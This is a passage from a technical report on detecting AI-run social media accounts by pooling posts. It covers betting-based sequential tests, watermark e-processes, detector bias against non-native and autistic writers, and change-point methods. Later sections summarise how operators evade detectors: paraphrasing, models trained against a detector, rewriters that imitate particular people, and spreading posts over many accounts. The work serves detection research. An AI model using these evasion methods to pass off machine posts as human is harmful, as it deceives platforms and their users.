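The three models in that average were not equally hard to detect. Most scores detected PaLM 2 within 100 texts, but several often failed to detect Gemini-1.5-Pro within 500. With GPT-Neo as the scoring model, Gemini-1.5-Pro's articles fell within the tolerance on five of the ten scores, so collecting more texts would not have helped. The averages also understate the waiting time because they count a failed run as 500 texts.

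A moderator wouldn't know the limits d and ε, so in a more realistic test the algorithm estimated them. It set d to twice the largest difference among the first ten texts from each source. For ε, it repeatedly split 20 XSum texts into two random groups of ten and doubled the average difference between the groups. With these estimates, detection took around 300 texts for most scores that used GPT-Neo. The estimates were usually too high, which slowed detection. For Fast-DetectGPT and Gemini-1.5-Flash, for example, estimation raised d from 7.6 to 10.4 and ε from 0.36 to 0.64.

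Some configurations no longer kept false positives below α. These were the two RoBERTa classifiers and, with Gemma-2B as the scoring model, entropy, DetectGPT and NPR. (DetectGPT and NPR both compare a text with slightly altered versions of itself.) Chen and Wang give two reasons:

- **The estimate of d was too small.** A later post could then differ from a human text by more than the algorithm had allowed for, and the wealth could become negative. Ville's inequality doesn't apply to such a bet.
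- **The estimate of ε was too small.** For DetectGPT with Gemma-2B, the two human collections differed by 0.35, while the estimated tolerance averaged 0.27. The test correctly detected a real difference, but both sources were human.

The second failure follows from how the algorithm estimates ε. It splits one collection at random, which measures the chance variation between groups of ten texts but not how much another writer or website differs from that collection. The estimate was large enough for Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. In one example, using 20 texts from each source instead of ten brought false positives below α for all scores and shortened most detection times. As with other account-level thresholds, setting ε using many human accounts would be sounder.

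The low false positive rates also come from only one human source, because all 1,000 runs drew their human posts from the same 500 Olympic news items. In the ideal setting, the researchers had set ε to that source's exact difference from the pool. Measuring how often the method flags people would require many human accounts.

The waiting times probably don't carry over to social media either. A 150-word article contains much more evidence than a short post, and the three models date from 2023 and 2024.

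### Comparison with repeated batch tests

Chen and Wang compared their method with permutation tests run on successive batches of 25 to 500 texts. One version of the tests used the same significance level for every batch. The other halved the level with each batch (α/2, α/4 and so on), so that the levels add up to at most α. Both versions usually detected the machine source after the first batch, but with small batches both could exceed the allowed false positive rate.

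Repeated testing explains only part of this result. The two human collections also differed, and a permutation test can detect that difference. The researchers looked at the test's p-value only when the observed difference exceeded ε, but in a small batch it can easily exceed ε by chance. With large batches, false positives were close to zero because the estimated ε was well above the real difference between the human collections. The same overestimate protected the betting method from false positives in this comparison.

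### Other kinds of text

Chen and Wang also experimented with news, stories and answers to medical questions, with machine versions by GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They had 150 texts per source and tested only the ideal setting. Fast-DetectGPT needed about 40 texts on average when the human pool contained the same kind of writing as the source, and about 80 when it didn't.

A detector can miss machine-written text entirely if it compares that text with a different kind of human writing. On the log-likelihood score, human-written stories differed from human-written news by 0.50 on average, but machine-written stories differed from the same news by only 0.16. A tolerance wide enough to avoid flagging the human stories would therefore have let the machine-written ones through too. Moderators should compare an account's posts with human posts from the same platform, in the same language and of similar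 length.

### Sources that use several models or mix in human texts

The method doesn't assume that a single model writes all the posts. Chen and Wang tested a source with 100 texts by Gemini-1.5-Pro, 200 by Gemini-1.5-Flash and 200 by PaLM 2, and the algorithm still worked. It also performed well with nearly all scores on a source with 200 human texts and 300 by PaLM 2. The null hypothesis there was that a person wrote every text, so rejecting it shows that some posts are machine-written, but not that software runs the account.

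Three in five texts in the mixed source came from the model that was easiest to detect. Smaller shares of machine-written text are much harder to detect. If only one post in ten is machine-written, the average score difference is a tenth of what it would be if every post were, and detection takes about a hundred times as many posts. In the simplified bet, the win rate would be 51% instead of 60%, and detection would take about 15,000 posts even with the best stake.

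The tolerance also sets a minimum share of machine posts, below which the account's average score doesn't exceed the tolerance and the test isn't guaranteed ever to detect them. If the account's human posts have the same average score as the pool, this minimum is 18% for PaLM 2 and 49% for Gemini-1.5-Pro, with Fast-DetectGPT and the estimated ε of 0.64.

### Bolder bets

The limit of half the wealth per post is often too low. Suppose g can range from −1 to 1 but is always −0.1. Staking half the wealth multiplies it by 1.05 per post, so it reaches 20 after 62 posts, whereas staking all of it multiplies it by 1.1 per post and takes 32 posts.

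*Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2025) allows stakes of almost the entire wealth. It adds a penalty that rises without limit as the stake approaches 1 or −1, which keeps the bettor from losing everything on one post. A second version also assumes that the next outcome will resemble the last one. On the Olympic news data, both versions detected machine sources faster on average than the original rule and kept the false positive rate below α. In a simulation where the source's average changed after 300 observations, the wealth rose sharply about 100 observations later. By observation 500, both new versions had reached the strictest thresholds, but the original rule had not.

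The bolder stakes help when scores differ consistently but by a small part of their possible range. They make no difference in the bet with a 60% win rate, because the best stake there is only a fifth.

### Sequential tests for watermarks

Watermarks remove the need for a human pool and a tolerance. In the Gumbel-max watermark, the secret key and the preceding text assign each token a number Y. In text written without the key, Y is evenly distributed between 0 and 1, whoever the author is. In watermarked text, it tends to be higher. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, turn each token into a bet. One of their rules multiplies the wealth by

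(1 − λ) + λ · (−log(1 − Y)),

where λ is the share staked. This factor averages exactly 1 on human text. With λ = 0.2, a token with Y = 0.95 multiplies the wealth by 1.40, and one with Y = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.94. The wealth in such a test is called an e-process, and the detector again stops when it reaches 1/α.

Su and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every unbiased test of this kind that can't be improved outright is such a product. Human edits slow detection by making some tokens uninformative, but they don't raise the false positive rate. In tests with OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the method was competitive with detectors designed for a fixed length. A moderator could carry the wealth over from one post to the next. But the guarantee requires each token's number to be independent of the earlier ones, and a person who repeats a phrase may get the same numbers again.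 The detector should therefore count repeated phrases only once.

Two later papers refine this approach. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) replaces the full evidence with a reduced version that keeps the guarantee. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) compares Ville's threshold of 1/α with one calibrated for the particular test. Ville's threshold is stricter than necessary when the number of posts is limited, because it covers unlimited monitoring. In the simplified bet, only about 3% of human accounts would reach a wealth of 20 within 150 posts, so a slightly lower threshold would still keep false positives below 5%.

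### Watching many accounts at once

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) runs a betting test on each of several data streams, with a false positive limit of α per stream. On a platform with a million human accounts, a limit of 5% per account would allow 50,000 false alarms, while a limit of 0.001% would allow ten. Under the stricter limit, the wealth would have to reach 100,000, which takes about 570 posts in the simplified bet, less than four times as many as the 5% limit requires.

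These numbers apply only to people whose average score is within the tolerance. If 1% of the million users differ from the human pool by more than ε, the test will eventually flag all 10,000 of them, however strict the limit is.

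## What must be true of the author for pooling to work?

Pooling methods such as the betting test with its tolerance ε treat an account's posts as repeated measurements of one source. This works if one source wrote all the posts, if a machine source kept the same model and prompt, and if the posts aren't near-copies or replies on a single theme. If the account's owner is human, the human accounts in the comparison group must also write like the owner, or these methods can wrongly flag that person.

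### Posts that resemble each other

Suppose an account's 100 posts are ten advertisements, each posted ten times with trivial changes. A detector gives all ten copies of an advertisement nearly the same score, so the 100 scores hold about as much information as ten independent ones. One person's 30 replies in a football thread cause a milder version of this problem, because the topic pushes all 30 scores in the same direction.

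If posts come in groups of c and two scores from the same group have correlation r, then n posts are worth

n / (1 + (c − 1)r)

independent ones. For the advertisements, c is 10 and r is 1, so 100 posts are worth 10. With five posts per thread and a correlation of 0.2, 100 posts are worth 56. The loss is a constant factor, so a moderator can make up for it by collecting posts from more threads.

The second theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues covers groups like these. It divides the n posts into groups that are independent of each other, where group j has cⱼ posts. Let Sᵢ be a number computed from post i, such as 1 if the post contains a certain habit and 0 if it doesn't. Within a group, the theorem assumes that

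E[Sᵢ | earlier posts] = ρ · (average of the earlier posts) + (1 − ρ) · E[Sᵢ],

where E stands for the expected value and ρ runs from 0 (no dependence) to 1. To reach an AUROC of A, the number of posts must then be on the order of

K + D/TV + √(K · D/TV),

with K = (1/TV²) · ln(1/(1 − A)) and D = Σ(cⱼ − 1)ρⱼ. Without dependence, D is zero and K alone remains, as in the theorem for independent posts.

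The formula seems to say that dependence adds a fixed number of posts, but D grows as the account keeps posting. If all n posts form one group, D is about nρ, and putting this into the proof gives

n ≥ ln(8/(1 − A)) / (TV − 2ρ)².

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.95, the proof requires about 510 posts when ρ = 0 and 2,000 when ρ = 0.025. It guarantees nothing when ρ is 0.05 or more. The proof by Chakraborty and colleagues covers a single group only when ρ is less than half of TV, although they conclude that detection is possible whenever TV is above zero.

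This restriction comes from the method of proof. In the model, the term (1 − ρ)E[Sᵢ] pulls new posts towards a value that all human accounts share, so the average over many posts settles there for any ρ below 1. With ρ = 0.1, an account needs only about 25% more posts than if its posts were independent. The model therefore describes someone who stays on one topic for a while, but leaves out permanent differences between people.

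### Permanent differences between people

A random-effects model includes these differences. It writes the score of post j from account i as

sᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where μ is the average for all accounts of that kind (human or machine), aᵢ is the distance between this account's own average and μ, and eᵢⱼ is random variation from post to post. The **intraclass correlation**, R, is the share of the total variance that comes from aᵢ. It also equals the correlation between the scores of two random posts from the same account, so a platform can estimate it by taking two posts from each of many known human accounts.

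The variance of the mean score over n posts is the single-post variance multiplied by

R + (1 − R)/n.

More posts shrink the second term but not the first, so n posts are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)R) independent ones, which is never more than 1/R. If a tenth of the variance lies between accounts (R = 0.1), 100 posts are equivalent to about 9 independent posts, 1,000 are equivalent to 9.9, and the limit is 10.

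The next table shows the effect on a score with an AUROC of 0.60 on a single post, assuming normally distributed scores and the same R for human and machine accounts.

| Intraclass correlation | 100 posts are worth | AUROC with 100 posts | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

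If the scores of posts from the same account have an intraclass correlation of 0.10, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human accounts can catch at most 12% of machine accounts, no matter how many posts are pooled. If the posts were independent, pooling 100 of them would catch 90% at the same false positive rate.

A moderator who wrongly assumes that an account's posts are independent also sets the threshold too low. With 100 posts per account, a threshold meant to flag 1% of human accounts would flag 24% of them. With 1,000 posts, it would flag 41%. The rate rises because the formula for independent posts lowers the threshold as posts accumulate, while the differences between people stay the same size.

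The intraclass correlation of 0.10 is only an illustration, and the real value will depend on the detector, the platform and the language. It deserves as much attention as accuracy on single posts. With 100 posts, a score with a single-post AUROC of 0.70 and an intraclass correlation of 0.20 reaches an AUROC of about 0.87. A score with a single-post AUROC of 0.60 reaches 0.96 with the same number of posts if its intraclass correlation is 0.01. Developers who choose a detector by its results on single posts could therefore pick the one that is worse at classifying accounts.

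### Pooling makes a biased verdict more certain

Averaging reduces random error but not bias. In the example with an intraclass correlation of 0.10, about 13% of people have a long-run average above that of the typical machine account. If the threshold is halfway between the human and machine averages, a person whose long-run average exactly matches the typical machine's has a 57% chance of being wrongly flagged with one post, 80% with 20 and 97% with 100.

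The best-known evidence of bias concerns people who write in a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays. The essays that all seven detectors misclassified had especially predictable wording.

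Later studies mostly find a smaller effect that varies between detectors. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, tested 16 detectors on student essays. Their company, Pindrop, says most of them flagged English learners more often than native speakers, usually by a small margin. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points out that the 2023 dataset was small and cites evidence that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers.

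Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, used two essays from each of 2,569 writers, nearly all of them learners of English in Asia. The writers' language proficiency and language environment affected the accuracy of almost every detector they tested. But the accuracy figures combine the learners' essays with machine-written imitations of them, so a low figure for one group doesn't necessarily mean its members face more false accusations.

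Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, finds that the worst errors affect formal writing by native speakers. A trained detector flagged 40% of their formal essays at a threshold meant to give 1% false positives. Non-native exam essays were easy to separate from AI text, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99. Smirnov attributes this to trained detectors relying heavily on how predictable a text is. Predictability helps them detect text from unfamiliar language models, but polished human prose is predictable too.

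Some scores avoid this bias. Smirnov measured how often each score ranked a formal human text above an informal one, where 0.5 means no preference. The result was 0.91 for log-rank, which is based on how high each token ranks among the scoring model's predictions. It was 0.45 for Binoculars and 0.33 for Fast-DetectGPT. The last two compare a text's predictability with the level expected from a model's predictions in that context.

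Even for a single author, better English can raise or lower the score. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers with professionally edited versions. For manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered the rate for MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Across the 13 detectors, false positive rates on the unedited manuscripts ranged from 0% to 100%. Those extremes probably reflect the detectors' default thresholds more than the writers. The study had no native-speaker group for comparison.

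Pooling posts by account can increase a detector's small bias against a group of writers. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. If each post were flagged independently at those rates, a moderator who flagged accounts with at least five flagged posts in 100 would wrongly flag 4.2% of accounts in the first group and 1.8% in the second. The ratio between the two groups' rates would rise from 1.3 for posts to 2.4 for accounts.

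The real gap between accounts could be larger or smaller. Chambers and Kelley used only one post per person, which prevents prolific writers from dominating the results. But with one post each, a rate of 1.9% could mean that the detector flags everyone occasionally or that it flags a few people almost always. Telling these cases apart requires several posts per person. Pooling does far more harm in the second case, to the few people who are almost always flagged.

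### Choosing the human comparison group

Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, tested detectors on Reddit and YouTube comments from 2019, when language models wrote very few comments. They used only comments of more than 50 tokens, yet found high false positive rates that varied by community:

| Detector | r/Republicans | r/Democrat | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |
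|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 14.6% | 15.2% | 21.4% |
| RADAR, a trained classifier | 40.0% | 62.5% | 72.9% |

Suppose a moderator uses Binoculars and sets the account threshold with human accounts from r/Republicans. If comments were independent, requiring 24 flags in 100 comments would wrongly flag just under 1% of human accounts there, but about 30% of those in r/BlackPeopleTwitter. The 30% is uncertain because the published rates have margins of error of three to four points, but the example shows how a seven-point difference in false flags per comment can become a much larger difference per account.

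A poorly matched comparison group can also make a detector look better than it is. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, collected 1,882 Russian texts, including human texts from existing publications and machine texts from four model families. A classifier given only where each text came from, not its wording, had a median AUROC of 1.0000. A classifier using 22 style features scored 0.9973. At a fixed threshold, the source-only classifier typically labelled every human text from an unfamiliar source as machine-written. A near-perfect AUROC on such a collection therefore doesn't show that a detector has learned to recognize authorship.

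Formatting can have the same effect. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) examined benchmarks of scientific abstracts in which the human texts had kept the line breaks of their source files. In one benchmark, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2.2% of machine abstracts. Counts of line breaks, extra spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes separated human from machine text with an AUROC of 0.996.

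Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written abstracts the formatting of human ones without changing any words. This reversed 42% to 58% of one public detector's correct verdicts on machine abstracts, after subtracting the reversals caused by a similar edit that used machine formatting. The scores from RADAR, another detector, barely changed.

Formatting is a particular risk for pooling because it tends to stay the same across an account's posts. A phone keyboard or scheduling tool may put the same quotation marks and spacing into every post. If a detector responds to them, the resulting error won't average out, however many posts the moderator collects.

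### Changes of model or prompt

An operator can switch to a new model or rewrite the prompt at any time. Tests of the mean score can still work if every model's text scores well above the human average. Methods that compare an account with samples from one suspected model fail more easily, because the samples may match only some of the account's posts.

Kirichenko measured the effect of the prompt by giving the same models the same writing tasks in different words. One version was neutral, and another included an instruction to avoid typical features of machine text. The second version lowered three machine-likeness scores and raised the fourth, which came from a language model acting as a judge. Formatting caused the drop in one of the three, and that score rose when Kirichenko left formatting out. A new prompt can therefore make an account look more human to one detector and more machine-like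 to another.

Pooling posts from before and after a prompt change gives an average that may describe neither period. If the old posts score as AI-generated and the new ones score as human, a long history under the old prompt can still get the account flagged. If the old posts score as human, that history hides new posts that score as AI-generated.

### Accounts with more than one author

A person who writes every post and asks a chatbot to polish it can look much like a fully automated account. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the commercial detector Pangram flagged 80.1% of research abstracts that AI had refined and 14.9% of the original abstracts, which dated from 2023 to 2025. Some authors may have used AI for those originals, so some of the flags on them may be correct. If a detector flags 80% of someone's polished posts, pooling them will show with near certainty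 that AI was involved, but not who chose what to say.

Model-written text also keeps traces of the model's style after a person edits it. Kirichenko's literature review describes an experiment in which 81 people edited model-written text. Their edits moved it towards their own style, but the result was still closer to the model's writing than to what they wrote without help.

Other accounts alternate between authors. A company's account may have one employee who writes posts by hand and another who uses a chatbot. The moderator can then ask what share of the posts is machine-written. If a detector flags a share f of the account's posts, the estimate is

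(f − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

With the earlier example detector, which flags 10% of human posts and 30% of machine posts, 20 flags in 100 posts suggest that half are machine-written. The standard error is 20 percentage points, so the true share could easily be from 10% to 90%. If the detector flags 14% of one person's own writing instead of 10%, this bias will make the estimate settle at 20% machine-written even if the person wrote every post.

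The average also can't distinguish an account that alternates between human and machine posts from one whose posts all score halfway between the two. The alternating account's scores are more spread out, but with a weak detector the difference is tiny. For a score with a single-post AUROC of 0.60, alternating raises the variance by about 3%, and that increase would reach two standard errors only after almost 8,000 posts.

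### Finding the post where the author changed

An account can also switch permanently from a person to a machine, for example after someone steals or buys it. The post where this happens is a **change point**. To find it with a detector score, a moderator can try every possible split of the n posts and compute

Zₖ = (mean score after post k − mean score up to post k) / (σ√(1/k + 1/(n − k))),

where σ is the standard deviation of scores within the account. The most likely change point is the k with the largest Zₖ. Because the method tries many splits, chance alone often produces a fairly large value, so a two-sided test at the 5% level needs a threshold of about 3 instead of 2.

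This comparison avoids the ceiling on pooling because the owner's personal average, aᵢ, is part of both means and cancels out if the machine posts shift it by the usual amount. With the weak score from the earlier example, Z averages about 2.7 for a switch after 100 of 200 posts and 3.8 for a switch after 200 of 400, and it keeps growing with more posts. But the method can't detect an account that was automated from its first post, and a new human owner or a new phone can also produce a change point.

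Kumarage, Garland and colleagues (2023), in *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines*, looked for changes in writing style rather than in a detector score. They measured features such as sentence length, punctuation, vocabulary variety and readability in every tweet, giving one series of numbers per feature. They then ran the PELT algorithm on each series to find changes.

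PELT divides a series into segments so that the values within each segment vary as little as possible, and adds a penalty for every change point to limit their number. Suppose eight tweets contain 3, 2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 0 and 0 exclamation marks. The squared distances from the overall mean add up to 17.9. With a split after the fourth tweet, the squared distances from the two segment means add up to only 2.75. If the penalty is 5, the total with the split is 7.75, which is less than 17.9, so PELT reports a change there. It finds the best division quickly by discarding split points that can't be part of it.

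If at least 15% of the features show a change point, the method reports a change of author at the position where the most features show one.

To test this, Kumarage and colleagues built 250 timelines of 25 tweets, each starting with human tweets and switching once to machine tweets. They generated the machine tweets with three sizes of GPT-2 and with GPT-Neo-1.3B, which they had fine-tuned on human tweets about vaccines, climate change and Covid-19. The method found the exact switch point in 82.2% of timelines and came within two tweets in 89.2%. A random guess would be exactly right about 4% of the time. The best alternative, which applied PELT to the output of a trained classifier, was exactly right in 79.5% and within two tweets in 88.9%.

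These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a real account today. Every timeline in the location test contained a switch, so the figures don't measure how often the method would report one in an ordinary account. The models are also old and had learned to write like Twitter users in general, not like the account's owner. A current model with access to the owner's earlier posts would probably change the style less.

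Frequent switches between human and model writing are harder to find than a single switch. Kirichenko's review cites a study of 1,445 texts that people and a model had written together. The best method for dividing and labelling the texts reached an agreement of only 0.52 with the true authorship, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In almost half of the texts, the average stretch by one author was three sentences or less. An account that alternates between human and model posts is easier to analyse in one respect, because the boundaries between posts are known, but each post may be no longer than those stretches.

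If an active account switches from human to machine posts, a betting test can take a long time to detect the switch because the human posts have already used up most of the test's wealth. In the simplified bet, 300 human posts typically reduce the wealth from 1 to about 0.002. After the switch, the bet takes about 450 machine posts to reach the threshold of 20, compared with 150 for a new bet. To detect the switch sooner, a moderator can start an additional bet every 50 posts. Ten such bets need a threshold of 200 each to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%, and a bet that starts just after the switch reaches that threshold in about 260 posts.

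## Can an operator avoid detection across many posts?

Most of the methods described so far were tested on machine text that nobody had tried to disguise. An operator who expects scrutiny can paraphrase posts, train a model to write text that detectors score as human, or imitate real people. These disguises can make a single post almost impossible to classify. Protecting a whole account is harder, because any consistent difference from human writing becomes easier to detect with more posts.

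### Disguises that leave the style intact

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tested common evasion methods on Reddit comments. In one test, they trained models to write text that a chosen detector would score as human. In another, they used software to rewrite machine text. The style detector in the table compares a text's style vector with those of 100 known machine texts. All values are AUROC.

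| Machine text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Style detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised, training test | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Model trained to evade Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Model trained to evade the style detector | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Undisguised, rewriting test | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrased by a general chatbot model | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrased by a purpose-built model | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
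| Rewritten by a style-transfer model | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Training a model against Fast-DetectGPT made both probability-based detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, do worse than guessing. The style detector's performance hardly changed, even when a model was trained against it. Across the study's seven disguises, the style detector averaged 0.95, compared with 0.66 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.70 for Binoculars. But those two detectors were already weak on undisguised comments, and two of the rewriting tools made the text easier for them to detect.

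The style detector had an advantage because its 100 examples were undisguised text from the same models. But a control detector that compared meaning instead of style averaged only 0.73 with the same examples, so the examples alone don't explain the result.

Even an AUROC of 0.95 is too low for judging accounts by single comments. If the scores of human and machine comments are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with that AUROC catches about half of machine comments at a false positive rate of 1%.

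Paraphrasing also weakens pooled detection. In 2024, Rivera Soto and colleagues applied their earlier style vectors to groups of five texts and found that detection fell as they paraphrased more of the groups. They recovered much of the loss by also paraphrasing the known machine samples and checking whether a group matched either version. In another study, Rivera Soto and colleagues found the same pattern with the newer LUSR vectors. In both studies, the defender used the same paraphrasing model as the attacker, whereas a moderator would have to guess which model an operator used.

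### A rewriter that imitates particular people

Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that the usual ways of disguising AI text fail because there is no general human style to aim for. They therefore built a rewriter that uses samples of one person's writing to imitate that person's style, while avoiding traits that detectors pick up.

They tested it on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and blog posts of 32 to 128 tokens. Nine detectors scored the texts: four based on token probabilities, two trained classifiers and three style detectors. For each number of texts N, they averaged each detector's scores over N texts, calculated the partial AUROC for false positive rates up to 1%, and reported the best detector's result.

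On single texts from the rewriter, all nine detectors performed close to chance. Pooling texts made detection easier, but the number needed varied widely. Five Reddit comments were enough to detect a model trained to evade Fast-DetectGPT, because its style was still recognizable. The rewriter's output stayed hard to detect up to about 50 comments. On blogs, about five posts were enough to detect it, probably because the researchers had trained it only on Reddit comments, which are much less formal.

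The evidence builds up well before 50 comments. In a further test with newer generating models, the partial AUROC for ten rewritten texts was 0.68 on Reddit, 0.62 on Amazon and 0.98 on blogs. These scores correspond to detecting about 36%, 25% and 95% of machine-generated collections, averaged over false positive rates from 0% to 1%. Without the rewriter, detection from ten texts was perfect.

### How far the result applies to real accounts

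A moderator can't know in advance which of nine detectors will work best against an unknown disguise, but can run all nine and allow each a ninth of the permitted false positives. If scores are normally distributed and the overall false positive rate is 1%, catching 90% of machine accounts this way takes about 45% more posts than using the best detector alone.

The need for 100 known machine texts is less of a problem, because none of them came from the rewriter and they don't have to come from the suspected model. On text by Mistral-Nemo, the style detector had a partial AUROC of 0.81 with examples from that model, and 0.75 or 0.76 with examples from either of two Qwen models.

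A bigger problem is that the pooled texts didn't come from accounts. The Reddit test set has 12,000 human comments by 12,000 people, so a collection of 50 human comments mixes 50 people, whose personal habits average out. Posts from a real person's account share that person's habits, so each new post adds less evidence. With the intraclass correlation of 0.10 from the earlier illustration, one person's posts would never provide more evidence than ten independent ones. The rewriter might then evade detection on Reddit most of the time, however many posts an account made.

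Better detectors could make evasion harder again. The researchers also asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, to identify machine text, and it did no better than guessing. Frontier models are now much better at this. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, report that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts while wrongly flagging 0.01% of English human texts. But those texts averaged 751 words, and the study didn't include the rewriter's output.

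Frontier models can also imitate a person's writing without special training. Epoch AI gave three of them five passages by a known author and asked for a new piece in the same style, then ran the results through commercial detectors available in June 2026. The detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, compared with at most 1% of texts from a basic prompt. In the worst case, Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's imitations of scientific writing.

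Epoch AI judged each passage of about 500 words separately, but its figures suggest that combining results across passages would help. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 495 human passages, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. If a moderator acted only when Pangram flagged at least two of a writer's five texts, and errors were independent, the moderator would catch 84% of imitators even if Pangram missed 48% of their texts. At most about 0.04% of human writers would be wrongly caught. The rule would catch fewer imitators if Pangram consistently missed imitations of certain authors.

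### Privately fine-tuned models

An operator can become hard to detect just by making posts more realistic. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics, including abortion, Brexit and climate change. They used both standard models and versions they had fine-tuned on ordinary tweets, at a cost of at most $26 per model. They did not try to evade any detector.

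When standard GPT-4o wrote the posts, a detector retrained on that model's output was right 99.9% of the time. When a fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote them, a detector retrained on the fine-tuned model's output was right 71.6% of the time. The commercial detector GPTZero, used without retraining, was right 94.5% of the time for the standard model and 49.4% for the fine-tuned one, where guessing gives 50%. In a study, 250 participants correctly classified 61.2% of tweets when the machine-written ones came from the standard model and 53.9% when they came from the fine-tuned one.

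Dawkins and colleagues tested only single posts, so their results don't show whether an account using these models could avoid detection across its history. I roughly estimate that ten posts would be enough for the retrained detector to catch 90% of machine accounts at a 1% false positive rate. This assumes that its false positive and false negative rates are equal, its scores are normally distributed and the posts are independent. Averaging scores from Binoculars would barely help, because its AUROC on the same model's posts was 0.495, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

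The retrained detector needs posts from the operator's private model, which a moderator usually won't have. Dawkins and colleagues tried training detectors on related models instead and concluded that this doesn't work well enough. Their results look more promising when posts are pooled. A detector trained on posts from a small fine-tuned Llama model was still right 65.3% of the time on posts from the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and on the same assumptions, pooling about 21 posts would make up for its lower accuracy. However, both models were fine-tuned on the same collection of tweets and given the same kind of prompt, so a moderator's own substitute would probably match the operator's model less closely.

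### Spreading posts over more accounts

Operators can also limit the evidence by posting less from each account. Suppose an operator wants to publish 2,000 posts, and the moderator uses the weak score from the earlier example, with an AUROC of 0.60 on one post and a 1% false positive rate per account. If posts are independent, the expected results are:

| Accounts | Posts per account | Accounts caught | Posts on surviving accounts |
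|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 18 | 210 |
| 40 | 50 | 23 | 840 |
| 100 | 20 | 23 | 1,530 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 49 | 1,950 |

With 100 accounts instead of 20, about seven times as many posts survive. But the operator has to create and maintain five times as many accounts, and each has less time to gain followers or a reputation. An account that posts once and disappears is almost safe from pooling, but few people are likely to see its post.

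Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, measured this trade-off with star ratings instead of text, by planting fake ratings in historical Amazon data. Their method first measures how unusual a product's ratings are in a given period, without looking at who gave them. It then adds up these measurements for each account that took part. When they kept the fake ratings the same but had each fake account give more of them, the AUROC for identifying those accounts rose from 0.500 to 0.797. The method doesn't cover operators who use each account only once.

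### Pooling across accounts

A moderator can respond by pooling posts from several accounts that seem to have the same operator. In the example, pooling five accounts with 20 posts each would raise the share caught from 23% to 90%.

The difficulty is finding the groups. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) compares the retweets, hashtags and links that accounts share. Very active accounts have many popular items in common by chance. In one dataset, the typical similarity expected by chance between two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 with 10 hashtag uses each to above 0.9 with 500. For each pair of accounts, the method therefore calculates how often two accounts with the same activity would be at least as similar if they shared items at random. It then multiplies each account's p-values across the three kinds of evidence and across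 all the accounts that share items with it.

This ranking averaged an AUROC of about 0.75 across nine state-linked operations. It was almost perfect for one Venezuelan operation but scored only 0.34, worse than guessing, for an Iranian one. The method also needs at least ten relevant posts per account, and only about half of the operations' accounts passed its activity filters. So an operator who publishes only a few posts from each account makes the accounts harder to link as well as harder to classify.

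Language models make linking posts even harder because they can word every post differently. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) inserted AI-written campaigns into real data from 195 Telegram channels. Detectors that looked for copied text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once the campaigns varied their wording, links and timing. Comparing the meaning of messages still revealed loud campaigns, even across languages, but not quiet ones.

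### When a group contains unrelated people

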